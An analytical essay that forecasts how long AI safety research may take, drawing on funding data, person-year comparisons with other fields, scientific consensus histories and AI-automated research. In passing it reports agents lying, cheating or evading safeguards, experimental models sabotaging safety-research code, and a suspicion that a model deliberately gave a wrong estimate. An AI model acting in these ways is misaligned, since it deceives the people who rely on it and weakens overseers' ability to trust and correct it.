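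Some evidence suggests that this planning affected who joined. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation funded by Open Philanthropy's field-building team among the four main influences on their careers. The survey selected on the outcome, because it reached people who had joined or probably would, so it could not show how many others went through the same programmes and left. The respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking. Still, 60% is a high figure for an open question, and it would be surprising if the programmes had made no difference.

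Nobody has planned the research to the same degree. Donors choose people and organisations, but researchers have started new lines of work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), without a master plan for the field. AI safety resembles molecular biology under Weaver in this respect, since he could choose capable people and pay for their instruments without knowing which questions would matter.

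For years AI safety depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The risks of relying on a few donors became clear in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had announced about $160 million in planned giving at its launch, but named AI safety projects had received only $18.7 million.

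Government funding has made AI safety less dependent on philanthropy. In a public tally of itemised AI safety grants up to mid-2026, eight government programmes in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union account for about $339 million, or 44% of the $764 million total. Most of this money has come since 2023. The share is somewhat misleading because it includes the budgets of government institutes as well as grants to outside researchers. Still, it is a large change from the years when most jobs in the field depended on a single foundation.

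Company money is the hardest to measure, because the tally leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. For example, interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants, yet the number of papers published on it each year rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed some of its leading researchers, so a forecaster who counted only grants would think one of the field's fastest-growing branches had almost no backing.

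Companies have their own reasons for funding a field, and they can stop. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, then disbanded the team ten months later. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A commenter on Snodin's study argued that a field could meet the definition of establishment with plenty of money from several companies, even if they were paying to influence its conclusions. The Hartford Foundation had no comparable interest in what geriatricians found.

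AI safety also differs from most of the planned fields in that it grew mainly in companies, non-profits and online forums. Hartford and Olin put much of their money into universities, which gave geriatrics and law and economics permanent posts and a steady supply of students. Growing outside universities probably helped AI safety expand quickly, since a training programme can take months where a doctorate takes years, and new groups did not need a department's approval. But it also left fewer people in jobs that would last if a donor withdrew. By contrast, once medical schools required courses in bioethics, every new doctor had to learn the subject whether or not the Kennedy Foundation was still paying. Computer science departments may now do something similar for AI safety, since Transformer reports that students are eager to study it.

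AI safety therefore belongs in different parts of the table at different times. A comparison with organic fields should count from the first researchers in about 2000, which makes AI safety about 26 years old. A comparison with planned and well-funded fields is fairer if it counts from about 2015, when large donors arrived, which makes it about 11.

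## AI safety compared with rival sets of fields

A forecaster may put AI safety's age at 26 years or 11, but either figure means little without a comparison to how long other fields took. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 counts person-years of work instead of calendar years, and by that measure AI safety can look half finished or barely begun.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

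The essay starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, of how hard AI safety might turn out to be. The diagram's five labels are "trivial", "steam engine", "Apollo", "P vs NP" and "impossible". P versus NP is the computer science question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The essay estimates how much work the three middle labels represent, and how much people have done on AI safety since 2001. Its estimate for AI safety is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000.

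| Comparison | Person-years of work | Period | 10,000 person-years as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 years, to 1900 | 33% to 67% |
| Rocketry through Apollo | About 3.5 million | About 70 years, to 1972 | 0.3% |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far, and perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 in all | 55 years so far | 17% or more |

These effort estimates came from language models and are very rough. For AI safety, one estimate from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. The author found no clear reason for the gap and considered whether one model was deliberately giving a wrong answer. The steam engine figure has a problem too, because part of it assumes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors over 45 years. If that many worked throughout, inspection alone would take at least 22,500 person-years, which is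 more than the low estimate for the whole effort.

The estimates also cover different kinds of work. The steam engine figure includes only people who worked on safety, while the rocketry figure includes everyone who helped get rockets to the Moon. The author chose this because making a rocket safe is hard to separate from making it work. Some of the hundredfold gap between the two figures therefore comes from the difference in who was counted.

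To place AI safety on the scale, the author asked what each project had achieved after a similar amount of work. Steam engine safety had received 10,000 person-years of work by the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry had received as much by about 1950, when the US Army had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and was starting to design an improved version. AI safety seemed less advanced than steam engine safety was in the 1880s but more advanced than rocketry was in 1950. The author therefore guessed that AI safety needs more work than steam engine safety but less than Apollo, and that it is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the laborious detail is left out.

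The author calls the estimate that 10% to 20% of the work is done a gut feeling, though it follows a long review of recent progress. In February 2025, for example, researchers reported that training a model on one harmful task could make it behave badly in general. By June, three papers had explained why and shown how to reverse it. If 10,000 person-years is that share of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. With the full range of effort estimates, the total could be 18,000 to 270,000.

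P versus NP was still unsolved in late November 2026, although AI had solved several other problems of similar fame that year. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) calls it a major unsolved question, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report only rumours of unpublished results. Researchers have proved that three broad families of methods cannot settle it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that nobody had a workable approach. The LessWrong essay, however, mentions two groups of researchers who think they may have found one.

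The total work an unsolved problem needs is censored because we haven't seen the work finished, so any figure for it is a guess. The totals for the other two comparisons are known because those efforts succeeded. The total for cold fusion is unknown because it never worked. If aligning superintelligence proved impossible, the claim that the field is 10% done would make no sense.

### Effort and calendar time

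Making steam engines safe took nearly three times as long as the Apollo program but less than a hundredth of the work. A forecaster who measures difficulty in years will therefore rank steam engine safety as the harder problem, but measuring it in effort reverses the ranking.

The two measures differ so much because fields grow. The essay uses a growth rate of about 20% a year for AI safety. At that rate, about half of the field's work since 2001 took place in the last four years.

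The forecast also depends on how fast the field grows. If it has grown steadily at a yearly rate *g*, the work done so far equals the current year's work divided by ln(1 + *g*). At 20% growth, that is about 5.5 years of work at today's headcount. If the field is 10% done, nine times as much work remains, which would take about 49 years at today's headcount. The table gives the years needed to finish under different assumptions about future growth.

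| Yearly growth from now on | If 10% done | If 20% done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 13 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 6 years |

None of these is fast enough if AI matches every human expert by 2030. Ord's median forecast leaves 12 years. At its present rate of growth, a field that is 20% done would finish in that time, and one that is 10% done would just miss. The essay's author hopes to have alignment solved within five years. At 20% growth a year, the field would by then be about 25% done if it is 10% done now, or 50% done if it is 20% done now. Raising growth to 50% would multiply the headcount by 7.6 over those five years but the total work by only about 4, because most of the new people would arrive late.

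These calculations treat all person-years as interchangeable, which is doubtful. If each approach to alignment takes decades of work that must be done in sequence, extra people cannot shorten it much. In an online debate about the size of the field, one commenter argued that a group of 20 often does better than thousands, and reported that leading alignment researchers complained of having to deal with so many newcomers. Forecasts based on calendar years err in the opposite direction by treating a year with five researchers the same as a year with five thousand.

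The better measure depends on what work remains. Testing models for known faults is easy to divide among many people, so effort is a reasonable guide. Adding effort is less likely to produce a missing theory. The essay's author accepts this for P versus NP, which requires a new way of thinking, but doubts that AI safety is like that. The author argues that most safety engineering consists of adding precautions and fixing faults until a system is safe enough.

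### Climate change, tobacco and scientific agreement

Neither measure includes the time it takes scientists to accept a result. Planned Obsolescence compares AI risk with climate change and tobacco, where acceptance took a long time, and compares scientific norms to a court's rules of evidence. A judge excludes rumours even if they are true, and scientists set aside speculative arguments even if they later turn out to be right. These standards make science slower than its most far-sighted members, such as Arrhenius, but they let people who started with very different opinions agree on the results that meet them.

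Large British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General named it as a cause in 1964, so tobacco took 14 years, compared with about 80 for climate change. Much of the gap comes from starting the climate count at one man's calculation and the tobacco count at substantial evidence. Counting climate science from 1958, when continuous measurements of carbon dioxide began in Hawaii, to the first Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report in 1990 gives 32 years.

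Planned Obsolescence argues that scientists almost certainly won't have evidence about AI as strong as in those two cases, but that they might still agree sooner because evidence about AI accumulates so quickly. AI researchers get new models to study every few months, whereas climate scientists had to wait decades for the planet to warm measurably. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and those debates are over. There are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards.

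AI also changes so fast that evidence about it goes out of date. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Tobacco researchers could repeat a study before the cigarettes in it became obsolete. Quick agreement among scientists about current AI models may therefore not extend to later ones.

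### Powered flight and Soares's pessimism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that agreement will come in time to help. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that understanding AI well enough to align it would also help companies make it more powerful, probably sooner than it would help them align it. Without a mature science of AI, officials also could not tell real solutions from fake ones. His third obstacle is that the theory has to work the first time a system is able to seize power. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it would fail for a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

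More hopeful people point to breakthroughs that surprised experts. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this story to argue that very powerful AI could arrive with little warning. But if researchers can't tell whether a breakthrough in AI is near, they can't tell whether one in alignment is near either, so their pessimism is weak evidence that a solution is decades away.

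This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that alignment will take decades, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is likely. People remember Wright's forecast because it was so wrong, which is selection on the outcome. Many researchers who thought their goal was decades away were right, or too optimistic. To estimate how often forecasts like Wright's fail, we would need a list that includes the unremarkable ones.

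Flight also differs from alignment in how its pioneers learned. A commenter on Soares's essay says the Wrights built and tested gliders, found that much of the published data was wrong, and collected their own. By one historian's account, they solved steering quickly once they had a good enough glider. The commenter concludes that researchers may need capable AI before they can learn to control it. Soares partly agrees. He expects that once human-level AI exists, alignment will be much easier, but so will destroying the world. The Wrights could crash a glider and try again. On his view, a field that cannot recover from one particular failure should not be expected to progress as fast as aviation did at the end, even if its researchers are just as good.

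### AI systems as researchers

All the comparisons so far involve fields in which people did the research, so they may be a poor reference class for a field in which large numbers of AI systems do research. In September 2026, an OpenAI system settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

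That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, in less than four days. At the same rate, agents could match the 3,000 to 6,000 person-years that people have spent on P versus NP in 25 to 50 days. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, so this might not solve the problem. But working at this rate breaks the link between effort and calendar time that any forecast from past fields depends on.

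Ordinary research is further behind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

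Success also depends on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Rundown AI reports that researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". None of this yet amounts to an AI system founding a research programme, but success rates that double in seven months could make past fields a poor guide within a few years.

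The main objection is that checking safety work may stay slow. Suppose a share *c* of the remaining work is checking that people must do at the old speed, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (c + (1 − c)/k).

By the forum commenter's figures, alignment needs another 15 to 30 years. Using AI to make everything except checking ten times faster would cut that to 3 to 6 years if checking is 10% of the work, but only to 8 to 17 years if checking is half. In the second case, even infinitely fast agents could at most halve the time.

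Mathematics shows how fast research can go when results are easy to check. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Landau-Siegel zeros, which are troublesome exceptions in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians had been unable to settle the question for decades, but the proof was eight pages long. Ben Green of Oxford soon produced a five-page version, which 凤凰网 says an expert could check in a few hours. Large numbers of proofs still take time to check. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them and revised 14 others.

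There is no equivalent of a five-page proof for the claim that an AI system will behave well once it has real power. Researchers can test the system in a laboratory, but Soares's third obstacle is that the laboratory differs from the real situation in the respect that matters. Some of the AI agents doing the research might also be misaligned, and in experiments misaligned models have sabotaged code meant for safety research. The LessWrong essay compares trusting such agents with the research to letting a possible fox design the hen house, and predicts that AI-assisted alignment will need more human supervision than almost any other research.

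OpenAI acknowledges much of this. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), says that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that nobody can assume safety research will keep pace. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI also hopes that an automated researcher could work on alignment, whereas no earlier field could hope that the thing it studied would help with the research.

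AI assistance affects the time available for safety research as well as the time needed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. Many forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive already assume this kind of acceleration. A pessimist who compares those forecasts with the pace of unaided human fields is therefore assuming that AI speeds up AI development but not safety research. An optimist who assumes faster safety research but uses a forecast without acceleration makes the opposite error. If AI sped up both equally, safety research would be as far along when powerful AI arrived as it would have been without AI's help.

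Companies could also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to do so voluntarily and governments to set mandatory safety rules. Slowing down would give safety researchers more time without making their research faster.

Past fields therefore remain useful for estimating how long the parts of research that still depend on people will take, such as settling disputes, building trust in results and persuading institutions to act. They are much less useful for estimating how long it takes to write code or run experiments. Forecasters will find it hard to separate the two because histories record the total time a field took, and rarely how much of it went on each part.

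### AI safety's age on the ten-field curve

A forecaster who accepts the ten technology fields as a reference class can use Snodin's curve to estimate AI safety's chance of becoming established soon. With S(*t*) again as the share not yet established after *t* years, a field that has reached age *a* without becoming established has a chance of

1 − S(a + 5)/S(a)

of doing so in the next five years. The result depends absurdly on the starting date.

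| AI safety starts in | Age in 2026 | Not established at that age | Not established five years later | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2001 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 2011 | 15 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 2015 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 2016 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

Dating AI safety from 2000, when Yudkowsky founded his institute, gives 0%, while dating it from 2001, when he published an early book-length work on making AI friendly, gives 40%. Either year fits Snodin and Kinniment's rule of counting from the first deliberate work. A start in 2016, soon after large donors arrived, also gives 0%, but a start in 2015 gives 22%.

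The estimate is more sensitive to AI safety's founding date than the field's real prospects are, because the curve falls only at the ages when one of the eight successful fields became established. Two of them did so at 26, and that drop still lies ahead of a field aged 25 but not one aged 26. No field became established between ages 5 and 16, so the method treats success at those ages as impossible. With a thousand fields, the drops would be small and close together, and a year's difference in age would hardly matter.

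One way to smooth the curve is to assume that an unestablished field has the same chance of becoming established every year. The ten fields spent a combined 259 years unestablished, and eight of them succeeded, a rate of about 3.1% a year. The chance over five years is then about 14%, whatever the starting date. Even if the fields were a random sample, eight successes would only narrow the five-year chance to a range of roughly 6% to 26%.

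But the constant rate is an assumption. Between ages 10 and 26, six fields became established in a combined 108 years of waiting, which implies about a 24% chance over five years. Choosing that range after seeing the data raises the estimate, because the range ends where two fields succeeded. This sample reasonably supports an estimate between 10% and 25%, but nothing more precise. All of these figures assume that AI safety is not yet established.

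### Whether AI safety is already established

AI safety may already have passed this point by Snodin's definition, which is based on funding, research groups and agreement on the main problems. Its funding now comes from more varied sources than before, and it has plenty of groups and applicants.

It is less clear that AI safety researchers agree on the main problems. The LessWrong essay's author thinks alignment is beginning to develop shared theories and methods, and may be splitting into two related fields, alignment and interpretability. Soares complained in 2023 that AI companies were using the word "alignment" for superficial results, such as a model that avoids bad language. People who disagree about what counts as a result have not fully agreed on the problem. But quantum computing and fusion counted as established mainly because governments had taken an interest, and AI safety would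 probably pass such a lenient test.

AI safety has prominent critics, unlike the eight established fields when they succeeded. *AI Snake Oil*, for example, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. The difference could mean that AI safety is not yet established, or that fields can become established despite such opposition and the sample was too small to include an example.

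If AI safety became established when government funding began to grow in 2023, it took about 22 years from its 2001 starting point, or 8 years from the arrival of large donors in 2015. Both figures are well within the range of the eight successful fields. The field would then have become established before the dates most forecasts give for very powerful AI, and the historical argument would be wrong about that end point.

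It could still be right about when developers will have reliable safety methods, because the central problem of an established field can stay unsolved for decades, as it did in fusion. AI safety still has 80% to 90% of its work left, according to the LessWrong essay's estimate, even if its funding is secure.
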